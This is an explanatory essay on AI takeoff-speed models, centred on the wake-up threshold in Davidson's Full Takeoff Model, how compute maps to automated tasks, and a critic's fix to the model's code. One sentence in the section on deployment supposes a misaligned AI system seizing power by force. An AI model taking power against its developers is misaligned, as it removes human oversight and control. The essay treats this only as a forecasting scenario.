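# Wake-up scenarios in AI takeoff models

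## What takeoff models measure

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a noticeable part of human cognitive work to being able to do all of it. Takeoff models estimate how many years that period will last. Some include a wake-up point, when investors and governments grasp AI's economic potential and start raising their spending on it much faster. The best-known model of this kind is the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published in 2023. His best guess is that the wake-up point comes when AI could automate 6% of cognitive tasks. The research institute Epoch AI wrote the model's code, and its paper *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a public website where visitors can enter their own numbers and see how the results change.

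*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate 100%. Davidson admits that the 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% the world might already look very different. A fifth of cognitive work is worth roughly $10 trillion a year, since the world economy produces about $100 trillion and about half of that pays for human labour.

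Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives practical reasons why the length of the period matters. A short takeoff leaves researchers less time to study AI systems that resemble dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. It also gives governments fewer clear warnings and raises the chance that one company or state pulls far ahead of the others.

### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Nvidia's A100 chip performs about 1e14 of them per second (a 1 followed by 14 zeros). A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, which Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* likens to "a massive amount of trial-and-error". GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 1e23 FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. One A100 would need about 32 years to do this, so developers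 spread a run over thousands of chips.

An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. Google's PaLM, which Davidson took as the largest training run when he wrote, used roughly 3e24 FLOP, about one and a half OOMs more than GPT-3.

Raw FLOP counts leave out improvements in algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. Effective compute includes them by multiplying physical computation by the efficiency of the software. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software, so a run of 1e25 FLOP in 2025 would count as 1e26 effective FLOP. This conversion makes the strong assumption that some amount of computation, even if absurdly large, would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020. Davidson uses AGI to mean AI, whether one system or many, that can readily perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

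He counts any part of a job as cognitive if the human brain does it or if someone could in principle do it remotely. A plumber does many cognitive tasks, including seeing and hearing the problem, choosing a plan, and deciding what to do from one second to the next, but physically turning the wrench doesn't count.

To express AI's abilities as a percentage, Davidson weights each task by its share of all the money people earned in 2020. If $1 in every $50 of pay went to time spent on email, email would weigh 2%. He sensibly keeps the weights fixed at 2020, because a task's share of the economy tends to fall once machines do it cheaply. If the weights followed current prices, AI's score would drop simply because AI had succeeded. The drawback is that nobody can look up AI's score. Davidson concedes that it will be hard to measure, and that people keep inventing tasks that no list from 2020 contains.

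AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from doing the necessary engineering and rearranging their work, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. For example, a model might write good presentations, but only from a plan in a particular format. The model readily performs the task if a firm would gain by getting its staff to produce such plans and could do so within a few months, but not if the firm would have to rebuild its way of working over five years.

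Davidson leaves the AI's running cost out of this measure, based on a rough calculation. A human brain may do the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP per second. Ten A100s match that, and each rented for about $1 an hour when he wrote, so brain-scale computation cost about $10 an hour. He acknowledges that the first AI able to do some valuable task could be very expensive to run. In that case, the relevant date is when automation becomes cost-effective.

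### Performing, replacing and deploying

An AI that can perform half of all cognitive tasks changes little if the world has only enough chips to run one copy. Davidson therefore says that AI can "automate" tasks only if it can perform them and enough copies can run to replace everyone who does them. If people write a billion emails a day, AI can automate email only when it could write more than a billion equally useful ones a day. Automating one task can also increase the number of copies needed to automate another. When people who used to write email spend that time programming instead, it takes more copies to replace the programmers.

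In this usage, AGI requires only the ability to replace human workers, while full automation also requires enough chips to do so. The difference hardly matters with Davidson's best-guess numbers, because training AGI takes so much computation that by the time anyone can do it, the world's hardware could run roughly 10 trillion copies. It would matter if AGI took much less computation to train, because AGI would then arrive when there were too few chips to replace everybody.

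None of this requires anyone to have deployed the AI. Davidson uses "capabilities takeoff" for the speed at which AI's abilities improve and "impact takeoff" for the speed at which its effects on the world grow, and he expects these speeds to differ. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guesses that AI will go from being able to automate 20% of tasks to being able to automate all of them in about 3 years, but that its actual use will take about 10 years to grow from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks, provided that AI does what its developers intend. Deployment would take longer because new technologies usually need decades to show up in growth figures, workers and firms resist being replaced, and people will hesitate (rightly, he thinks) to hand over important decisions.

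The order could also reverse. Regulation might keep AI out of most of the economy until a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers never intended, takes power by force. Nearly all of the impact would then come at once. In a milder version, AI companies keep their best systems for internal research and release them only after they become superhuman.

Economic impact is at least measurable. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Davidson's economic measure is the time annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. But output is a poor guide to what AI can do. It may rise only long after dangerous abilities exist, and a shortage of machines and buildings can hold it down however much cognitive labour is available. Davidson therefore puts most weight on capability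 measures, which he can forecast with more confidence, although no statistic yet tracks them.

### The starting point in Bio Anchors

The Full Takeoff Model extends an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), known as Bio Anchors, estimates when someone could train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold.

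Davidson's model starts from a training requirement, which is the amount of computation that would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. Nobody knows this number, so Cotra based her guesses on biology, using quantities such as the computation that a human brain performs or the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* counts six of these reference points, or anchors, with a combined spread of more than 20 orders of magnitude. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she assigned a 10% probability to every anchor being much too low. Davidson takes her median to be 1e35 FLOP and adds one order of magnitude because AGI is harder to reach than transformative AI, which gives his best guess of 1e36 FLOP.

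The rest of the model extrapolates smooth trends. In the best-guess version that Davidson summarises, better algorithms halve the compute needed to train transformative AI every two to three years. FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. The budget for the largest training run also doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of US GDP, then grows by 3% a year. Transformative AI becomes possible once that budget can buy the required compute.

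Cotra acknowledged that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her main evidence was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that matching AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, took about 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, which means the requirement halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers could not optimise directly for a system that did not exist yet. Astral Codex Ten reports that this was the most damaging mistake in the forecast. Algorithms for frontier AI have become about 3 times as efficient each year, while she and Davidson expected about 1.3 times.

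The same retrospective says both forecasters came close on spending and the price of computation. That looks generous for Cotra, because if spending and computation per dollar each double every 2.5 years, training compute grows by a factor of about 1.75 a year, whereas *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs grow by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. Part of the difference comes from developers training models for longer, which neither forecaster counted.

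The method has held up better than the numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that a new paradigm would make the calculation irrelevant, just as no budget could have bought an airplane in 1900. According to Astral Codex Ten, this had not happened as of 2026.

### Growth rates that add

Both forecasts rest on one identity:

effective compute of the largest run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

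Doubling any of these factors doubles the result. And because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the growth rates add:

g(effective compute) = g(software efficiency) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent)

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which, with 2020 algorithms, a weaker AI takes 1e30 FLOP to train and AGI takes 1e36, a gap of 6 orders of magnitude. Each year, spending on the largest training run grows by 30%, FLOP per dollar by 40% and software efficiency by 40%, which sum to 110% a year.

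These are instantaneous rates, which compound continuously, so a rate of 110% means multiplying by e^1.1, or about 3, each year, rather than by 2.1. Six OOMs are a factor of a million, whose natural logarithm is about 13.8. Dividing that by 1.1 gives 12.6 years, which Davidson rounds to 13. If the three figures were ordinary annual percentages, the yearly multiplier would be 1.3 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2.5, and the same distance would take nearly 15 years.

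The time this identity gives depends heavily on the growth rates. Cotra's three trends contribute about 28% a year each, or 84% together, and at that rate 6 OOMs take a little over 16 years. Once her training budgets hit their ceiling, the total drops to 59%, and 6 OOMs would take 23 years. Actual growth has been faster than either rate. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, put growth over the previous decade at about 1 OOM a year, with 0.5 from higher spending, 0.1 from cheaper computation and 0.4 from better algorithms. The newer figures in Astral Codex Ten's retrospective come to 10.7 times a year, which is also about 1 OOM. At that rate, 6 OOMs take six years.

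So far, this calculation covers a single training run. It gives the time between two levels of ability, but doesn't account for whether there are enough chips to run all the copies, or for training data, which the Full Takeoff Model doesn't track either. A bigger weakness for studying takeoff is that each rate stays fixed throughout, which assumes that AI worth trillions of dollars a year would not change budgets or laboratories.

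Davidson made two major changes to deal with that. In his model, software and hardware improve in response to research spending rather than on a fixed timetable. They follow semi-endogenous growth models, in which progress comes from accumulated research effort and each further step takes more of it. In Bio Anchors, chips get cheaper at the same pace however much is spent on chip research, while in the Full Takeoff Model more spending makes them get cheaper faster.

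His other change is to let AI that falls short of AGI do some of the work. An AI that can perform a third of cognitive tasks makes the economy larger, which provides more money for training, and does part of the research on chips and algorithms. Both effects help produce a better AI, which can perform more tasks.

In the Full Takeoff Model, the wake-up is triggered when AI becomes able to take over a certain small share of cognitive work. That AI is still several OOMs of effective compute short of AGI. Spending on chips, training runs and research then starts to grow faster. The research spending improves hardware and software, but each improvement costs more as the easier discoveries run out. AI also takes over more of the research itself, so the last OOM before AGI takes much less time than the first one after the wake-up.

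## How the wake-up point is defined

The Full Takeoff Model advances through time in small steps. According to Davidson, at each step it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and converts it into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can automate. It then calculates how much software and chips will improve, and how much budgets will grow, before the next step.

Wake-up is an extra check in this loop. While the share is below 6%, the people and money going into AI grow at close to their recent rates. At 6% and above, the model uses faster rates. For example, staff and equipment for hardware research grow by about 4% a year before wake-up and 17% a year afterwards. Growth also speeds up for software research and for the fraction of the world's chips that the largest training run uses. Only the growth rates change, so budgets don't jump at wake-up but climb more steeply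 from then on.

The rest of the loop depends on production functions, which are formulas for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. Epoch's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists three, one each for ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each takes capital, labour, effective compute, the current level of automation and a general productivity term as inputs. Their output in one step determines how much capital and compute exist in the next, and how much AI can automate. Labour and general productivity follow paths that AI doesn't influence.

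Davidson finds that the chips for running AI are rarely the limit, so the date of wake-up depends almost entirely on the size of the largest training run.

### Who wakes up, and to what

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson has in mind governments of powerful countries, leaders of large technology companies, and militaries. When he wrote, governments, chipmakers and investors already knew that AI mattered strategically, but he thought their budgets made sense only if they expected far less from it than he did.

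He believes that AI well short of AGI could double world output several times over. Even one doubling would add about $80 trillion a year. By comparison, he put annual sales of AI chips at around $20 billion and research on such chips at perhaps a few billion. He guessed that staff costs for AI software were between $10 billion and $100 billion a year, reasoning that DeepMind alone spent about $1 billion and the whole field perhaps 10 to 100 times as much. These numbers are rough, as he says himself, but even if they were ten times higher, they would still be far below $80 trillion.

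Wake-up is the point at which the important actors see this mismatch and try to close it. Davidson expects them to increase investment as fast as they can until it reaches trillions of dollars a year. Buyers would then pay for more computation than anyone can supply, so the limit would be how quickly engineers can design better chips and factories can make them. Davidson counts military and security uses among the reasons to invest, and a defence ministry may pay for those even if they have no commercial market.

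### What 6% is worth

Davidson values 1% of cognitive tasks at about $0.5 trillion a year, which is 1% of the roughly $50 trillion the world pays for labour. The 6% of tasks that AI could automate at wake-up would therefore be worth about $3 trillion a year. That is 30 to 300 times the size of the AI market, which the estimates he found put at $10 billion to $100 billion. He inferred from the same estimates that AI when he wrote could readily automate less than 1% of tasks.

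The $3 trillion is what people earn for the work that AI could take over. The effect on total output could be larger, because those people would do other work. The *Takeoff speeds report* includes a quick calculation for the 20% mark. If AI takes a fifth of the tasks, workers move to the remaining four fifths, and each of those tasks gets 25% more labour. Investors eventually add machines and buildings in proportion, so output also rises by 25%. For 6%, the same reasoning multiplies output by 100/94, a rise of about 6.4%, or a little over $6 trillion a year in a $100 trillion economy.

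Davidson warns that his figure for 20% could be off by a factor of two in either direction. It could be too high because it treats physical work as if AI could do it, or too low because AI may do the automated tasks better and in much larger quantities than people did. If the same margins apply at 6%, the value at wake-up is between $3 trillion and $13 trillion a year.

Because the threshold doesn't depend on deployment, actual AI revenue at wake-up may be far less than the $3 trillion in Davidson's calculation. If firms had captured a tenth of that amount, an investor looking only at sales would see an industry bringing in $300 billion a year.

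### From compute to a share of tasks

The model uses two numbers to convert compute into automation. The first is the AGI training requirement, named "top" in the code. The second is the effective FLOP gap, which is the ratio of the effective compute needed to train AGI to that needed to train AI that can perform 20% of tasks. Davidson's best guesses are 1e36 FLOP for the training requirement and 1e4 (four orders of magnitude) for the gap, though his evidence for the gap is thin.

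The code computes u, the seventh root of the gap, and divides `top` by powers of u. With a gap of 1e4, u is 10^(4/7), or about 3.73.

| Share of tasks AI can perform | Training requirement | With top = 1e36 and gap = 1e4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | top | 1e36 |
| 50% | top / u^4 | 5.2e33 |
| 20% | top / u^7 | 1e32 |
| 10% | top / u^8.5 | 1.4e31 |
| 5% | top / u^9.5 | 3.7e30 |
| 0% | top / u^10.5 | 1e30 |

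Dividing the AGI requirement by u seven times is the same as dividing it by the gap once, so the 20% requirement is 4 OOMs below the AGI requirement. The other powers of u place each milestone at a fixed fraction of that distance. For example, the 50% requirement is always four sevenths of the way down from AGI to 20%, measured in OOMs.

Between rows, the model interpolates linearly in the logarithm of compute. Since 6% is one fifth of the way from 5% to 10%, and the requirements in those two rows differ by a factor of u, the requirement for 6% is top / u^9.3. With the best-guess numbers, this is about 4.9e30 FLOP. When the largest training run reaches 4e30 FLOP, AI can automate a little over 5% of tasks, and spending still grows at its earlier rate. At 5e30 FLOP, the share has just passed 6%, and the faster growth rates apply.

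With a stated gap of 4 OOMs, wake-up is about 5.3 OOMs below AGI. The distance from wake-up to AGI in OOMs is always a third longer than the stated gap (9.3 / 7 ≈ 1.33). This is easy to forget because the model uses 20% as the starting point for takeoff and 6% for spending. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a referee's comments on Davidson's work, suggests starting takeoff at wake-up by default so that readers have one less concept to remember. Takeoff would then cover 5.3 OOMs and take longer, but the events in the model would not change.

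The bottom row of the table gives a score of zero to AI trained with less than 1e30 effective FLOP. This has the strange result that AI automates nothing until training runs have grown about five and a half OOMs from PaLM's 3e24 FLOP, and then goes from zero to wake-up with less than a fivefold increase in compute. At the 84% growth rate that Cotra's three trends add up to, that increase would take just under two years.

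Tasks are also more densely packed further up the table. An extra OOM of compute adds about 9 percentage points to AI's share near the bottom and about 22 points between 50% and 100%.

Davidson chose the shape of the low end partly for convenience, and it doesn't match his expectations. He thinks the distance from 1% to 20% is at least roughly as big as the distance from 20% to 100%, which would make it 4 OOMs or more, but in the table it is about 2. If 1% of tasks took 1e28 FLOP and the milestones above it spread out accordingly, wake-up would come around 1e29 FLOP, roughly 7 OOMs before AGI.

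Uncertainty about the gap has an even bigger effect. Davidson considers anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. If the top of the gap stays at 1e36 FLOP, a gap of 1 OOM puts wake-up at about 5e34 FLOP, and a gap of 8 OOMs puts it at about 2e25, less than ten times PaLM's effective compute. The largest gaps can conflict with what AI could do in 2023, so his simulations discard any combination of inputs that implies AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy.

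### When a harder AGI brings wake-up forward

The model uses a single number, the gap, to set the spacing of tasks both above and below the 20% mark. A critic who examined the code showed that this can produce results that are hard to defend.

Suppose someone who accepted Davidson's best guesses still expects scaled-up language models to manage 20% of tasks as predicted, but now thinks the hardest tasks need much more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error from rewards, can take a lot of compute. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-1, a language model of almost the same size. This person therefore raises the requirement for AGI from 1e36 to 1e39 FLOP and leaves the requirement for 20% of tasks at 1e32, which widens the gap from 1e4 to 1e7.

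Nothing in this story makes the easy tasks any easier. In the model, however, wake-up comes about 2.4 years sooner.

The 20% requirement is top / u^7 and the 6% requirement is top / u^9.3, so wake-up always takes 1 / u^2.3 of the compute needed for 20%. That fraction is about one twentieth with a gap of 1e4, and about one two-hundredth with a gap of 1e7, where u is exactly 10. If the 20% requirement stays fixed, making AGI harder widens the gap and so lowers the requirement for wake-up.

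Wake-up can come sooner even if 20% automation becomes harder to reach. The critic's example starts from the numbers preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who expects AGI to take much less compute than Davidson does. Raising his AGI requirement from 3e29 to 1e33 FLOP and his gap from 1e2 to 1e5 roughly triples the compute needed for 20% automation. But by the formula, the compute needed for 6% automation falls from about 7e26 to 2e26 FLOP.

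The critic wrote a replacement that ties the early milestones to the 20% requirement alone:

| Share of tasks AI can perform | Training requirement in the critic's version |
|---|---|
| 100% | top |
| 50% | 0.00508 × top + 0.99492 × (top / gap) |
| 20% | top / gap |
| 10% | 0.13895 × (top / gap) |
| 5% | 0.03728 × (top / gap) |
| 0% | 0.01 × (top / gap) |

The replacement uses odd-looking decimals so that it agrees with the original at Davidson's best guesses. The two versions give different results only when someone changes those guesses. The following table gives the effective compute needed for wake-up under each version. The first three rows use combinations of values for which Davidson reports AGI dates, the fourth is the reinforcement-learning story, and in the last row AGI takes only slightly more compute than 20% automation.

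| AGI requirement | Gap | 20% requirement | Wake-up, original | Wake-up, critic's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 | 1e3 | 1e30 | 1.0e29 | 4.9e28 |
| 1e36 | 1e4 | 1e32 | 4.9e30 | 4.9e30 |
| 1e39 | 1e6 | 1e33 | 1.1e31 | 4.9e31 |
| 1e39 | 1e7 | 1e32 | 5.0e29 | 4.9e30 |
| 1e32 | about 1 | 1e32 | 1.0e32 | 4.9e30 |

The problem also arises with ordinary inputs. When Davidson moves from his middle case to his pessimistic case, in which AGI is very hard to develop, the 20% mark becomes ten times harder to reach, but the compute needed for wake-up only roughly doubles. Investors in the pessimistic case therefore wake up surprisingly early relative to the 20% mark.

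In the reinforcement-learning story, the critic's version leaves the wake-up point unchanged and makes takeoff last 11 years, compared with about 8.6 years in the original. Not all of the difference comes from wake-up, because the critic's version also raises the requirement for 50% automation from 1e35 to about 5e36 FLOP, so AI takes longer to become a major help with research.

The last row of the comparison shows the critic's other scenario, in which 20% automation still takes 1e32 FLOP, about 7 OOMs more than GPT-4, but a clever trick is then enough to automate the rest. The trick might resemble chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out its reasoning before answering. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* treats this kind of surprise as a serious possibility and says it wouldn't be shocking if one led to full automation within a few years.

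With a gap of about 1, u is also about 1 and all the milestones in Davidson's table have the same value. AI can do nothing until 1e32 FLOP, when it can do everything, so there are no early successes to prompt investors to wake up. Compared with his best guess, wake-up comes 3 years later and AGI a little over a year earlier, after a takeoff of just over nine months. In the critic's version, the wake-up date is unchanged and AGI comes 3.4 years earlier, because investment starts long before the trick arrives. Takeoff is only 0.1 years longer.

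Davidson replies that if tasks are bunched together above 20%, we should expect them to be more bunched below 20% too. That's reasonable for some changes of mind. For example, someone who decides that a small increase in general ability opens up many jobs at once should probably narrow the gaps throughout the table. But the reply doesn't work for the reinforcement-learning case, where the reason for thinking AGI is harder applies only to the hardest tasks. The critic points out that if bunching were the same everywhere, there would be little reason to have a separate number for the gap.

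The critic admits that the replacement also has a weakness. It fixes the distances below 20%, so evidence about the gap cannot move 10% and 20% closer together or further apart. The critic meant it mainly to expose the assumption. Using one number for the spacing above 20% and another for the spacing below would let users set each separately, although the number for the low end would be another guess.

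### Demonstrations and the threshold

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson writes that decision-makers will wake up, at the very latest, when AI actually produces tens of trillions of dollars a year. He expects them to do so much earlier, without waiting for a particular percentage, because impressive demonstrations will make it obvious that AI could soon take over large parts of cognitive work.

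A threshold of 6% already allows for some of this, since $3 trillion is well short of tens of trillions and the AI only has to be capable of the work. But it still requires AI that firms could use profitably within a year. A demonstration could persuade a government to build data centres without meeting that requirement. For example, a system that solves a hard scientific problem might still be too slow, too expensive or too unreliable for any office to use.

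AI could also score high without persuading anyone. Davidson thinks self-driving cars and a few similar successes could take AI most of the way to 6%. They would be worth a lot of money, but it isn't clear why they would convince a finance minister that AI was about to replace lawyers and engineers.

Davidson suggests that the extra money could come from AI companies reinvesting their product revenue or from outside investors attracted by demonstrations. These would probably begin at different times, because companies earn revenue only after deployment, while outsiders can invest before there is a useful product. He models neither in detail and calls his assumptions about investment "hacky". He uses a single threshold to represent both, which also means that every government, company and army in the model wakes up at the same moment.

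The model also doesn't include firms that weigh costs against expected profits. Davidson has called this a significant weakness. He gives the example of AI companies that create a lot of value but can't capture enough of it, and so struggle to raise money for training runs much above $5 billion, even after many important actors have woken up. In the model, reaching 6% is enough to make spending accelerate, whether or not earlier investors got their money back.

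With the best-guess numbers, lowering the threshold to allow for demonstrations makes less difference than one might expect. In the table, 1% of tasks corresponds to about 1.3e30 FLOP, so cutting the threshold from 6% to 1% brings wake-up forward by a little under 0.6 OOMs, or about a year and a half at the 84% growth rate. The exact threshold therefore matters less than the accuracy of the table. No threshold above zero can bring wake-up below 1e30 FLOP. To represent investors who get excited by a demonstration at 1e27 FLOP, a user would have to change the gap or the AGI requirement, or raise spending growth in the years before wake-up.

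## The effective-compute gap between wake-up and AGI

Davidson measures the gap from the 20% mark. Measured from wake-up, his best guess rises from 4 OOMs to 5.3, and his range from 1 to 8 OOMs becomes 1.3 to 10.6. At a steady 1 OOM a year, roughly the recent pace, the smallest gap from wake-up would take 16 months to close and the largest more than ten years.

Nobody has trained AGI, so nobody can measure the gap. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates it from the behaviour of AI systems, brain sizes and how firms organise work. Davidson calls his conclusions very tentative, and he ranks the gap second among the inputs that are both important and uncertain, after the AGI training requirement.

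Davidson pictures the gap using a landscape by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Each task is a patch of land whose height represents how hard the task is for AI. Arithmetic and chess lie low, while art and science are near the peaks. The rising water represents AI's abilities. Davidson makes each patch's area proportional to what people earned for the task in 2020, so the gap is how far the water must rise between covering a fifth of the land and covering all of it.

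### Upper bounds

If AGI requires 1e36 FLOP, the gap is at most about 11.5 OOMs, because the largest training run used 3e24 FLOP and produced AI that was nowhere near doing 20% of cognitive work. Davidson guesses that a run 300 times larger, at 1e27 effective FLOP, would still fall short of 20%, which lowers the maximum gap to 9 OOMs.

Davidson uses revenue to set a tighter upper limit on the gap. Market estimates suggested that the value AI added was doubling about every two years, while the largest training run grew by about 1 OOM over the same period. Suppose AI trained with 3e24 FLOP could already do 1% of tasks, worth $500 billion a year. Reaching 20% of tasks, worth $10 trillion a year, would take more than four doublings at 1 OOM each. That would put the 20% mark above 3e28 FLOP and the gap below 7.5 OOMs. Davidson doesn't know how reliable the market estimates are, and each OOM may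 add more value as AI improves.

The upper bound also explains why the gap shrinks if AGI is easy to train. If AGI requires 1e30 FLOP, only 5.5 OOMs separate it from PaLM, and AI has to go from performing less than 1% of tasks to 100% within that range. Davidson's best guess for the gap then drops to 2 or 3 OOMs. If AGI requires 1e38 FLOP or more, his guess rises to 5 or 6, partly because he would then expect the hardest tasks to need a kind of training that uses much more compute. In his simulations, which exclude gaps too large to be consistent with what AI could already do, the median is 3.3 OOMs rather than 4.

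### Evidence from AI systems

Training GPT-3 took about 100 times as much computation as training its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson adds a factor of three for better algorithms, which makes the step about 2.5 OOMs. Based on trying both models, he guesses that once AI can do 20% of language tasks, two more steps of that size would let it do the rest, so the gap would be about 5 OOMs.

This relies on an impression of how much better GPT-3 is, and Davidson worries that people may be bad at noticing differences between systems much less intelligent than themselves. He also lowers the figure to about 4 because of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model that got more from the same compute by training on more data relative to its size. With this method, a step like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would have taken less compute.

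Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the scores of GPT models on a set of language benchmarks. If scores rise linearly with each OOM, the first benchmark passes 90% about 4 OOMs before the last. With S-shaped curves, the gap is about 5. Davidson leaves out the text-completion benchmark because it closely resembles what GPT models train on, which lowers the gap to about 4. He subtracts another OOM to account for Chinchilla. He then adds 2 as a guess at how much more paid work varies than benchmarks, which researchers choose to be neither trivial nor hopeless for current models. His final figure is 5 OOMs.

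AlphaStar took 10,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-1, which suggests that the gap could be even larger. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, David Schneider-Joseph points out that this factor might come on top of the spread among language tasks. If reinforcement-learning tasks also differ among themselves by 4 OOMs, the easiest language task and the hardest reinforcement-learning task could be more than 8 OOMs apart. This wider spread matters only if people pay for AI to do both tasks.

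Go gives a much smaller figure. An intermediate amateur is about 2,800 points below the best player in the world on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to the rating of DeepMind's AlphaGo, so covering the human range takes 4 to 9 doublings, or roughly 1 to 3 OOMs. Since hardly anyone pays an intermediate amateur to play Go, the range can instead start just below professional level, which halves it to 1,400 points and the compute to between 0.5 and 1.5 OOMs.

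Schneider-Joseph doubts that progress within one field is evidence about the size of the gap between the useful tasks that are easiest for AI and those that are hardest. AI surpassed every human at Go before it had begun to do many other kinds of work. Davidson accepts that a single game understates the gap, but he still gives such evidence some weight. Schneider-Joseph seems right, at least about Go, since AlphaGo's rating would be the same whether automating plumbing required 1 more order of magnitude of effective compute or 10.

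Davidson's other argument for a large gap concerns the training horizon, a concept from Bio Anchors. The horizon is how much data a model must process, on average, before its developers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but a model learning to run a company might have to wait months to find out whether a decision worked. For a model of the same size, training compute grows in proportion to the horizon. A year has about 30 million seconds, so going from a one-second to a one-year horizon adds 7.5 OOMs. Davidson expects the real difference to be smaller, perhaps from ten seconds to a month, which still adds more than 5. He gives this argument little weight because the concept is debatable and AI at the 20% mark might need long horizons too.

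### Evidence from brains

Comparisons between brains suggest a smaller gap. After a few hours looking at studies of brain volume and IQ, Davidson concluded that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. He then treats a larger AI model as if it were a larger brain. A tenfold increase in size equals about 24 successive increases of 10%, which would add roughly 110 points, the difference between an IQ of 45 and 155. His intuition is that this would be enough to cross the gap.

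The training compute this takes depends on how much data the larger model needs. If data grows along with the model, a model ten times as large takes 100 times as much compute, and the gap is 2 OOMs. But people with larger brains don't get more years of experience to learn from. If AI models also needed no extra data, the gap would be 1 OOM. And if an IQ of 70 is enough for the easier tasks and 125 for the hardest, the gap could be as small as 0.5 OOMs.

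The calculation extrapolates from a correlation among ordinary people to a tenfold difference in brain size, which is larger than the difference between any two healthy adults. It also assumes that AI has human-like strengths and weaknesses. Davidson notes that someone with an IQ of 45 can't multiply seven-digit numbers in their head, yet calculators have done this for decades.

Comparing species avoids the first problem but not the second. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and Davidson allows another factor of three for better "software". If that difference is enough to cross the gap, the gap is 1 to 2 OOMs. A rat's brain is about 100 times smaller than a human's, or 1,000 times after a similar allowance for software. He thinks it "not crazy" that rats could do a fifth of cognitive tasks if evolution had selected them for it, which would imply a gap of 4 to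 6 OOMs. He finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible and settles on about 3 OOMs.

These estimates also assume that larger brains use more data. Schneider-Joseph finds some support for this across species. Human babies take about 8 months to reach a certain stage in understanding that hidden objects still exist, while cats, with far fewer neurons in the cortex, take 2 weeks. He puts the relationship at close to two weeks per billion neurons, though his figures range from 8 weeks per billion in cats to 2 in humans. He knows of no similar evidence from comparing people with each other, so he would lower the IQ estimate from 2 OOMs to 1.

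He also argues against the view that AI will go from chimpanzee level to human level in one quick step. Primates have very similar minds, so a chimpanzee whose brain kept growing would overtake people at most tasks at about the same time. AI works differently and will probably become useful in many fields long before it is better than people in all of them. He admits this isn't conclusive, since an AI far superhuman in some fields might find ways around its weaknesses in others.

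### When jobs resist partial automation

Even if tasks differ greatly in difficulty, firms may be unable to use AI for the easy parts of a job until it can do nearly all of the job. Because Davidson counts a task only when firms could profitably hand it to AI within a year, this would push the 20% mark closer to AGI.

He illustrates this with a toy model in which the economy contains 100 small tasks, each job uses 90 of them, and a firm can't use AI in a job until the AI can do 80 of those 90. If AI masters the tasks in random order, it will have mastered almost 90 of the 100 before a typical firm can use it. Almost no automation happens for a long time, and then most jobs become automatable at about the same time.

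Davidson gives this argument as much weight as the differences in compute between domains, but doesn't quantify it. Schneider-Joseph objects to representing these obstacles with a smaller gap. Slow reorganisation and a small gap might both shorten takeoff, but the years in between could look completely different. He would rather the model include the delays themselves.

### Combining the evidence

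The *Takeoff speeds report* gives each kind of evidence a weight from 1 to 5:

| Evidence | What it implies about the gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AGI training requirement | Upper bound | 5 |
| Limits of AI in 2022 | Tighter upper bound | 3 |
| Differences in compute between domains | About 5 OOMs, with 8 plausible | 4 |
| Progress within one domain | About 5 OOMs | 3 |
| Training horizon | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
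| Animal brains | About 3 OOMs, with 1 plausible | 2 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 3 OOMs, with 0.5 plausible | 3 |
| Difficulty of partial automation | Smaller | 4 |

When these conflict, Davidson takes a weighted average, with some adjustments, and arrives at about 4 OOMs. A plain weighted average of the five rows with best guesses, counting "more than 5" as 5, gives 4.2.

Schneider-Joseph thinks averaging these figures is a mistake because several of them are lower bounds. If brain sizes show that the gap is at least 2 OOMs and benchmarks show that it is at least 5, then it is at least 5, not 3.5. Davidson agrees that the brain comparisons understate the gap because they leave out AI's uneven strengths, so it is odd that he lets them lower his average.

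His 4 OOMs therefore look low as an estimate of how much tasks differ in difficulty. The main argument for 4 OOMs or fewer is that firms have trouble with partial automation, for which the report offers only a toy model.

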